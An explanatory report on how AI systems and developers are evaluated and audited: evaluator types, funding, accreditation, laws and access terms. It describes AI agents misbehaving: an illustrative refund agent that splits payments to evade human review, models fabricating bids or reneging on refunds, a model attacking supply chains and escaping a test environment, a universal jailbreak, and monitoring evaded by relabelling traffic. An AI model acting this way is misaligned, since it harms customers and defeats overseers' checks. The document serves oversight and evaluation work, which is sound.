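# Evaluating the values, actions and outcomes of AI systems as a continuing institutional practice

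## What is being evaluated, and what an evaluation consists of

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured judgement of the system, or the organisation that built it, against a stated standard, based on collected evidence. Developers, the companies and other organisations that build AI systems, evaluate their own products. Government institutes, non-profit groups and commercial firms evaluate them from outside. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists some decisions that depend on the results: whether to release a model, which safeguards to ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should target. When Anthropic calls a new Claude model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests.

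Evaluators have to decide whether to judge a system's values, its actions or the outcomes of its use. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

### Values, actions and outcomes

A system's values are the priorities that show in its choices across many situations, especially when two goods conflict, such as being honest and making a sale. Evaluators can't observe values directly, so they infer them from what the system says about itself and from the pattern of its choices. An action is something the system does on a particular occasion, such as sending a message or moving money, and evaluators usually judge it by whether the rules allowed it. An outcome is what follows from the action for the person the system is dealing with and anyone else affected.

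An invented example shows how a system can do well on one of these and badly on another. An online shop puts an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) in charge of refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders and can send money back. Under the shop's rules, it must check the customer's identity, refund faulty goods within 30 days of delivery, and refer any refund above $100 on one order to a member of staff.

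When the shop's manager asks the agent what it cares about, it says that customers deserve honesty and that it must follow the shop's policy. Then a customer writes in about a kettle that broke twelve days after delivery, and the agent replies that the refund period is over. The agent stated good values but acted badly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a similar case in a simulation, where AI models each ran a vending business for a simulated year and were told to maximise their closing bank balance. A customer asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, and the model agreed but then backed out. It finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 at $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 at $3,591, so an evaluator who looked only at the balance would have ranked it best.

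Suppose a customer returns a $60 child's car seat because the strap came loose. The agent checks her identity, refunds the money and closes the ticket, all within the rules. The outcome is still bad, because no rule required the agent to report safety defects and the shop keeps selling the seat.

In the opposite case, the shop owes a customer $140 for a coffee machine. The agent sends two refunds of $70, each below the limit, and the customer has the money in minutes. Staff would have approved the payment anyway, so the outcome is good. But the shop set the limit so that a person would review large payments, and an agent that has learned to avoid that review by splitting refunds can do the same when a claim is fraudulent.

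Real cases can be harder to judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from a public benchmark. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, got the user a better result. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the transcript will include that claim, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The two require different evidence, and in the car seat case the evidence of the outcome is outside the shop's software.

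### The chain from question to decision

Every evaluation moves from a question to a claim, a standard, evidence, a judgement, a report and a decision, even if nobody writes them down. Suppose the shop wants its staff to stop reviewing the agent's refunds in the evenings. It asks whether the agent will stay within its authority when nobody is watching. That question is too vague to check, so the shop asks the agent's supplier for a claim, which is a statement that evidence could support or refute. The supplier claims that the agent never refunds more than $100 on one order without approval.

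NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, distinguishes evaluations that check a developer's claims from those that apply independent criteria. Checking claims lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims. But the developer decides what to claim, and therefore what gets checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, notes that verification has limited value when a company claims only that it thought about safety before release. The refund agent's supplier has said nothing about wrongful refusals, which the customer with the dead kettle would want to know about. The shop therefore adds its own criterion that the agent must grant valid refund claims of $100 or less.

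A standard defines what counts as failure. The shop decides to allow no breaches of the refund limit, and wrongful refusals in at most 2 percent of valid small claims. It writes both figures down before the test starts, as Bogen (2025) recommends in *Assessing AI*. The rule against any breach is strict because small failure rates add up over many claims. Anthropic uses a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this equals *p* to the power *k*. On that assumption, an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time has about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row, and one that respects the refund limit 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of handling a hundred large claims without a breach.

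To gather evidence, the evaluator runs 300 simulated conversations in which a second AI model plays the customer. In 60 of them, the shop owes more than $100. Anthropic outlines a test for this kind of agent. Within ten turns, the agent must verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation, and the ticket must end as resolved and the refund as processed. Another model grades the agent's empathy and clarity. Checking each refund against the $100 limit would miss the coffee machine case, because $70 is below the limit, so the evaluator has to add up the refunds on each order.

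The agent splits the refund in 4 of the 60 large claims and wrongly refuses 3 of the 240 small ones. The judgement is that the supplier's claim is false and that the agent meets the shop's own criterion. Explaining why the agent fails takes more interpretation. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that people often present benchmark scores as direct measurements of capability, when they are inferences that depend on a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. The agent might have split the four refunds because it read the rule literally, taking "refund" to mean a single payment, or because it tends to give way to insistent customers. If all four splits followed a threat of a bad review, the second explanation becomes more likely, though four cases are limited evidence. The test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property its makers say it measures, is also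 uncertain because simulated customers may not push the way real ones do.

The evaluator's report lists the model version, its instructions and tools, the conversations, the two thresholds, the results and what remained untested. The head of customer service then decides what to do. For now, staff keep reviewing refunds in the evenings, and the supplier changes the payment software so that it totals refunds by order and blocks anything above $100 without approval. The figure of 4 in 60 no longer applies to the system in use, so the evaluator has to run the test again.

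### Capability and disposition, model and system

That repair changed what the agent could do but not what it tended to do. A capability is something a system is able to do, while a disposition, which most of the technical literature calls a propensity, is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Evaluators measure a capability by trying to get the system's best performance, and a disposition by leaving several courses of action open and observing which one the system takes. For the refund agent, whether it can work out that two payments of $70 evade the limit is a question of capability, and whether it splits a refund this way when a customer pleads is a question of disposition. A weak agent may appear well behaved only because it cannot work out how to evade the limit, so a more capable model in the same role could behave worse.

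Predicting a system's behaviour requires knowing both its capabilities and its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. In the paper's experiments, predictions of performance improved when they took propensities into account. Anthropic counts safety evaluations as tests of propensity, since they measure a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. They cover requests with harmful aims and innocent ones that carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

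Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents by having them run vending machines, makes the same distinction. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real machines and more than 500 users, the company monitors how well the agents do the job and, separately, whether they misbehave, for instance by scamming customers. A highly capable agent can still misbehave. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 set a record in the company's simulation, with an average closing balance of $11,182, but fabricated supplier bids while doing so.

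The shop's repair also depended on the difference between a model and a system. The model is the trained network that produces text and other output. The system is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory and any checks imposed by other software. The agent could evade the limit when it was written only into its instructions, but the same model could not evade it once it was built into the payment software. Anthropic holds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), evaluators of a model alone often ask whether an output is correct, but for an agent they must ask whether it behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints.

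Brundage and colleagues extend the point to the company. They use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component in isolation and drawing conclusions about the whole, which for them includes governance. At the shop, governance would include who may edit the agent's instructions and who reads the alerts. The setting also matters. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that the same evaluation of how well a system classifies things means something different in healthcare than in entertainment.

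### Testing, evaluation, audit and impact assessment

Bogen surveyed the field in January 2025 for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights non-profit in Washington, and found that people often used the terms auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming and evaluation interchangeably, and so expected different things from them. Even a single term can cover different methods. Red-teaming, for example, means attacking a system to expose its faults, and the right way to do it depends on the purpose. An organisation that wants to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad range of testers who are free to choose what they try, while one that wants to check a particular safeguard may do better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol. Bogen recommended first deciding the purpose (to inform, to evaluate, to communicate or to bring about change), and then how broad the inquiry should be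 and how independent the people who conduct it should be.

The four terms in the table overlap in practice, but they name different pieces of work.

| Term | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A procedure that gives a system an input and scores the result | One simulated customer with a $140 claim, and a check on the total refunded |
| Evaluation | A judgement against a stated standard, usually on the evidence of many tests | The finding that the agent exceeds its authority |
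| Audit | An evaluation in which an outside body verifies a developer's claims and checks its systems and practices against a standard | An independent firm inspects the supplier's logs, interviews its staff and repeats the tests |
| Impact assessment | An account of the effects a system may have on people, often drawn up before use | The shop works out who would lose most from wrongful refusals, such as customers who write little English |

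Usage still varies. Brundage and colleagues call the broad activity "assessment", keep "evaluation" for measuring and describing a system or company, and use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. A term's legal meaning can be narrower still. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, dealt with algorithmic discrimination and required impact assessments covering a system's intended uses, its potential risks, and how the organisation using it would measure and reduce bias.

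### From a series of studies to an institution

If the shop ran its test once, acted on the result and forgot about it, that would be a study. Evaluation becomes an institutional practice when a body has a mandate to do it, publishes its methods, repeats the work, keeps records that others can compare over time, and reports to someone who is obliged to respond.

Evaluations need to be repeated because what they evaluate keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and the software around them and as users change their habits. Repeated results are of little use if they can't be compared, so NTIA favours replicable methods and standard formats for results, though it concedes that trade secrets may make replication difficult. A developer that knows the exact test items can prepare its system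 for them, but an evaluator can publish the method and withhold the items. A company may compare its own results over time using a set of tasks that were once hard for an agent and that it now passes almost every time. Anthropic recommends running such a set continuously, because a falling score is a sign that something has broken.

The duty to respond to an evaluation's findings is easy to leave out. Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that even evaluators with deep access may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model from the regulation of online platforms. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor returns a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and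 any verdict other than "positive" must come with suggested improvements and a timeframe for making them. Bogen doubts that this will be enough, because the law lacks concrete expectations of how platforms should deal with particular risks.

### Outside testing before 2025

Outside testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, had few of these features before 2025. The field was very young. Apollo Research marked its first anniversary in May 2024 (Apollo Research, 2024). Its early work included a demonstration, prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive its users. Developers took part voluntarily and largely on their own terms. Even at the end of 2025, after the field had grown considerably, Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days,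 that most could only query a model as any customer could, and that confidential contracts governed the work. Earlier testing was probably no more thorough.

Most of the testing also came late. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes outside evaluations as mostly pre-deployment tests run through external interfaces, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before public release. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American government institutes with using such tests to find safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the tests came too late to address harm that arises while a developer is using a model internally, and they showed little of the procedures and controls around the model. Evaluators began to get a different kind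 of access only recently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the non-profit METR had started to receive employee-like access as embedded evaluators working inside the company.

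## Choosing who evaluates: the kinds of body, their funding and their powers

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, at least six organisations had evaluated it. OpenAI's own staff did much of the testing. The system card, the report OpenAI published with the model, also covers tests by the commercial security firm Irregular, the specialist groups Apollo Research and SecureBio, and government institutes in Britain and the United States. These bodies differed in who paid them, who appointed them and what they could see, but none of the outside evaluators could have stopped the release.

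### Developers' teams and the outsiders they invite

A developer appoints and pays its own evaluation team, which usually sees more than any outsider. OpenAI's team tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from the company's internal research, which an outside group would not have had. But the team works for people who want to launch the product. Brundage and colleagues describe how safety teams can be pressured to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a deadline, and warn that close colleagues may stop voicing doubts. Some companies have an internal audit department that is partly independent of the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues consider it not independent enough to convince anyone outside the company.

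Non-profit evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, Transluce examines models' internal workings, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. METR looked beyond the model itself in its analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, drawing on what the company had told it privately about its plans. Philanthropists and AI developers fund these groups. Because the groups have no power to compel a developer to do anything, the developer decides which of them to invite and what to show them. Its contract often limits what they may publish.

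In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, formed the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. A small evaluator can cite the standard when a developer offers terms that fall short of it, but the developer can refuse to improve them.

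Commercial firms work on similar terms and are funded by their fees. One of them, Irregular, found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of its 11 long cyberattack scenarios, against 5 for GPT-5.4, at a much lower cost per success. The firm also develops defences and helps AI companies secure their systems. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep consulting strictly separate from auditing, as financial auditors must. They also see a role for accounting firms, law firms and penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Conventional security auditing is mature, and some leading developers already buy it. Checks for dangers specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), are far less developed, so a respectable security certificate may be little evidence of protection against them.

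### Government bodies

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) after the first AI safety summit in 2023 and funds it, so no developer can cut its budget. The institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most governments do. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that this OpenAI model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute tested the model before release, in simulations with some safeguards off, to see what it would attempt if nothing intervened. An evaluator that depended on OpenAI's fees would have had a reason to choose a milder title.

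Britain funded the institute, but its access to new models still depended on the US government and the companies that built them. The same month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, from AISI until American authorities had tested them. In October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request.

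The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. It received two versions of GPT-5.5, one close to the version OpenAI launched and one that refused fewer requests, and tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities. A government evaluator answers to politicians rather than clients. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had begun receiving informal reports from staff of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name. The arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence.

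The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal backing. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order the maker to restrict, withdraw or recall it. In that version of the Act, these enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026.

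Governments also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its members are nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, and the European Commission. Most members took part in a joint exercise to test AI agents in 2025. The network is informal and cannot require anyone to provide a model. It is better suited to work on methods, such as checking whether two institutes get the same result from the same test.

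### Scorecards from public information

Some groups can evaluate developers without anyone's permission because they grade them on their published safety policies. Examples are AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index. These groups have never had special access, so a developer cannot punish them by withdrawing it.

Evaluators who rely on public information also have the least access. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information is often misleading and rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether a company held back bad results. A developer that wrote careful policies and ignored them could score well. The AI Safety Index also asks experts for their own judgements, which probably draw on information the companies have not published, but readers cannot tell how much that information affected a grade.

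### When the evaluated company pays

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please it. Fixing the fee in advance, whatever the result, removes the most direct incentive, but the auditor still knows that the company will choose whom to hire next year.

A company can distort the published results by choosing which report to release, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the supplier of the refund agent hires five firms to test it, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of missing the split refunds. The chance that at least one report is clean is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If the supplier may publish whichever report it likes, the shop is likely to read that the agent respects its limits. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this, and they want the public to know who conducted each assessment and on what terms.

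Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as examples of the danger when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Some professions therefore treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that this rule would be hard to meet. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees would receive almost 17 percent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could also work outside frontier AI.

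Owning shares creates a similar conflict, since many people who understand these systems hold shares in the companies that build them. The paper recommends barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. It also recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

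An evaluator funded entirely by philanthropy still needs access to the developer's next model, and it may soften a finding to keep that access. Changing who funds evaluators will therefore solve only part of the problem while the developer still controls access.

### Other sources of money

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives: payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, payment by business customers in high-risk sectors, a levy on the industry, or a mixture. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to want an accurate audit. But some insurers have started to exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to work better for the everyday use of AI systems than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing new ones, so insurers might leave the most worrying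 questions unfunded.

Evaluations funded by business customers would have a similar gap. A hospital has good reason to pay for evidence that a system gives sound medical information, but less reason to pay for a study of whether the same model helps someone attack a power grid. A regulator's fund could cover both, provided the regulator is free of political pressure.

A small levy could raise enough money. The paper's loose estimate is $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit of several weeks to a few months, and $1 million or more for a deeper one. A levy of 0.1 percent on a developer with $500 million in revenue would raise $500,000. Someone independent would still have to choose the auditor, or the old conflict of interest would return even if the levy paid for the audit.

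There is little evidence on how well these institutional models work, and Brundage and colleagues do not choose among them. They call for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, before current practices become harder to change.

### Accrediting auditors and overseeing them

Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors should do most AI audits under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep pace with the industry, and because no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. Their case deserves some caution, because several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to do the audits. But they object just as firmly to purely private auditing, which they expect to be done only for show unless there are public rules on independence and competence, and penalties for negligent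 work.

They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers. The lowest would certify a basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then earn endorsements in fields such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organisation would gain accreditation based on its qualified staff and quality controls, and some buyers, such as governments, could require it. People without credentials could still do limited technical work. They see university researchers as the obvious recruits, since the whole field employs perhaps a few hundred specialists and strict entry rules could leave too few auditors.

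Accreditation shows that an auditor was competent when it qualified. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" to check the quality of the auditor's later work. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the firms that audit American listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit body that could pay private-sector salaries, and a government would give final approval to its standards. It would inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their credentials. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether it reached the same conclusion.

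Such a body could fall under the influence of the industry, the auditors or a single government. To prevent this, the authors would draw much of its board from outside both AI and auditing, let several governments appoint and remove members, and draw its funding from several sources. They admit that financial auditing still suffers from conflicts of interest and box-ticking after its reforms, so copying its regulator would not guarantee good audits. Until a legislature acts, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund watchdogs that publish figures on the number and quality of audits at least quarterly.

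Auditors also need some protection from the companies they criticise. A developer whose share price fell after a bad report might sue, and most auditors have far less money than the developers they examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for work done in good faith and to accepted standards. They advise against blanket immunity because it could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for a harm that the audit should have caught.

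### What the law requires

American state laws mostly rely on developers to report on themselves. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework (a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks) and to report serious incidents. Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Illinois does require one, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift from disclosure to verification. The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of its scale.

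| Law | Dates | Main threshold | Outside evaluation | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | No audit required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | No audit required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
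| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | Independent audit every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

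New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* printed before final passage gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, a practice that Brundage and colleagues say has improved results in financial auditing. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

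The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly asked for "demonstrated competence" but created no scheme to accredit auditors and no body to inspect their audits. An auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which largely means whether it wrote a framework on ten listed subjects and then followed it. The developer also sets the thresholds at which it would regard a model as dangerous, so it could pass the audit with a weak framework.

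The fines under Illinois's frontier AI law are small relative to the revenue of large developers. A developer with $500 million in revenue that skipped its first audit would risk a fine of at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of its revenue, which is about the price of a thorough audit. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €500 million is €15 million, or 3 percent. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law.

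The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must obtain independent external evaluations, including after release, provided they can find qualified evaluators. While evaluators are scarce, that condition could let developers skip many of these evaluations. Many developers had signed by the end of 2025, but Brundage and colleagues name Meta and the Chinese companies as notable exceptions.

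Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress in July 2026. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the act would require independent audits under a single national standard, and warns that federal legislation could override state rules.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

None of the American audit requirements was in force when AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026. The institute found a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It had taken experts only six hours to develop. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

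In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair was good enough. He accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning suspicious accounts. But he objected that government testers could not verify whether a model was safe to release, and that the company had no duty to listen to them. Anthropic or any other developer could have done the same.

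AISI's account, relayed in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, matches OpenAI's on the jailbreak and the failed check. OpenAI added that it had run separate campaigns with outside experts, and that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak those campaigns had confirmed. This is better evidence than a bare assurance because it shows that known attacks had stopped working. But AISI had needed only six hours to find a new one, and it did not get to try again.

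The US government's next steps dealt with part of the complaint. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported in June that a new order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. That could leave time to retest a repaired safeguard. But the scheme was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

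Later that month, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Outsiders could not see what standard officials were applying. The administration settled its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

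The administration continued to prefer cooperation. At the end of September, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported another order and an agreement with the industry, which the vice president presented as an alternative to regulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to relying on faith in institutions where verifiable evidence was needed.

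Hashim's two complaints call for different remedies. A contract that let AISI retest the final safeguards before launch would have dealt with the failed check. Only a law can oblige a company to act on the result, and the law would need to specify which results should delay a release. If a government delays models by private request and uses an unpublished standard, the public has little more information for judging the decision than when a company approves its own models.

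### Matching the body to the job

An institution that uses several evaluators should choose ones with different weaknesses. Two non-profits that both depend on a developer's goodwill may stay silent for the same reason, whereas a group that publishes scorecards can at least ask publicly why a promised evaluation never appeared.

| Body | Jobs it suits | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Frequent tests during development, and work that needs internal data | Gives way to launch deadlines or shares its colleagues' blind spots |
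| Non-profit evaluator | Specialist tests, new methods and review of a developer's reasoning | Softens or narrows its findings to keep its access |
| Commercial firm | Security testing, and repeated audits against a settled standard | Tries to please the client that will decide whether to hire it again |
| Government institute | Tests that touch on national security, and findings that a private group might hesitate to publish | Loses access or comes under political pressure, and cannot make a developer act |
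| EU AI Office | Demanding information, and enforcing legal duties | Has strong powers but may lack the specialists or the political support to use them |
| International network | Comparing methods and running joint tests | Agrees on methods but cannot obtain models or enforce findings |
| Scorecard group | Comparing published policies and exposing broken promises | Rewards good documents because it cannot see what the company does |
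| Accredited auditor under an oversight body (proposed) | Regular verification of a developer's claims and practices | Ticks boxes, or answers to an overseer that the industry has captured |

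## Agreeing access, independence and publication

An evaluator probably has the most bargaining power before work starts, when neither side knows what the evaluation will find. The terms to settle then include the right to retest a repaired safeguard, a right AISI lacked with GPT-5.5. Until recently, evaluators negotiated such terms one contract at a time and mostly in secret. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes did not disclose who had tested their models.

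### Two published baselines

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, is meant as a baseline for these contracts. Brundage and colleagues cite it as a source on payment that does not depend on the findings, disclosure of conflicts of interest, the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods, and the permitted uses of what the evaluator sees. The standard also gives evaluators a common way to report the conditions they worked under, so readers can compare engagements. METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted it early.

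The forum turned to evaluators who work inside companies in an open letter of 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The company does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and pays them nothing that depends on their findings.
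2. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact a report only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
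4. The company may not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. They need protection from lawsuits and funding that will survive a bad report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

Several signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from these conditions. The letter is also not binding, and its signatories want such conditions codified and enforced.

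### The terms to settle

The strong terms in the table follow the recommendations of GovAI, Brundage and colleagues, and the forum's letter. The weak ones are illustrations, though some resemble clauses in real agreements.

| Subject | Weak term | Strong term |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Queries to one finished model, as any customer could make | The internal models, tools and monitoring systems that the developer's own risk assessors use |
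| Records | Documents that the developer selects | Any relevant record on request, with a reason for each refusal |
| Staff interviews | A short list of approved employees | Private conversations with any relevant employee |
| Methods | The evaluator repeats tests that the developer chose | The evaluator chooses the tests and the criteria for success, and may follow up surprises |
| Conflicts of interest | A general assurance of independence | No equity, no other business and no payment tied to findings, with all remaining ties published |
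| Redaction | The developer may remove anything that is not already public | The developer may remove only listed kinds of sensitive information |
| Delay | Publication waits until the developer is ready | A fixed period to repair dangerous faults, followed by publication |
| Disputes | The developer's project manager decides | A quick appeal to the board or an independent arbitrator |
| Retaliation | The developer may sue or end the work after a bad report | The contract protects work done in good faith, and the funding continues |
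| Limits of the work | The terms themselves are confidential | The evaluator may publish what it asked for, what the developer refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

Access to live systems can reveal undocumented faults. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its own AI agents. GovAI calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitoring missed it.

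METR had a harder time at OpenAI that summer. It and another group, Redwood Research, had six days on site to investigate how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

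Records are easier for a developer to provide, but also easier for it to provide selectively. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, a written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous the developer's systems are. METR's non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer in that position may not know which documents to ask for. GovAI therefore recommends that the developer grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share the reason. Brundage and colleagues go further and want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do.

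Developers have good reason to fear leaks, since evaluators who work on site will come across secrets that have nothing to do with their task. The usual protections are monitored company devices, limits on what evaluators may take away, and cooling-off periods before they can work for a competitor. Companies negotiating a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members see the other side's confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict.

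In interviews, employees can explain how a procedure works in practice and where they think it fails, which written records may not show. They are less likely to be candid if their employer chooses who may speak.

The choice of methods can determine the result. If the refund agent's supplier had insisted on comparing each payment with the $100 limit, the evaluator would have found no breaches. The contract should also protect the tests. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent.

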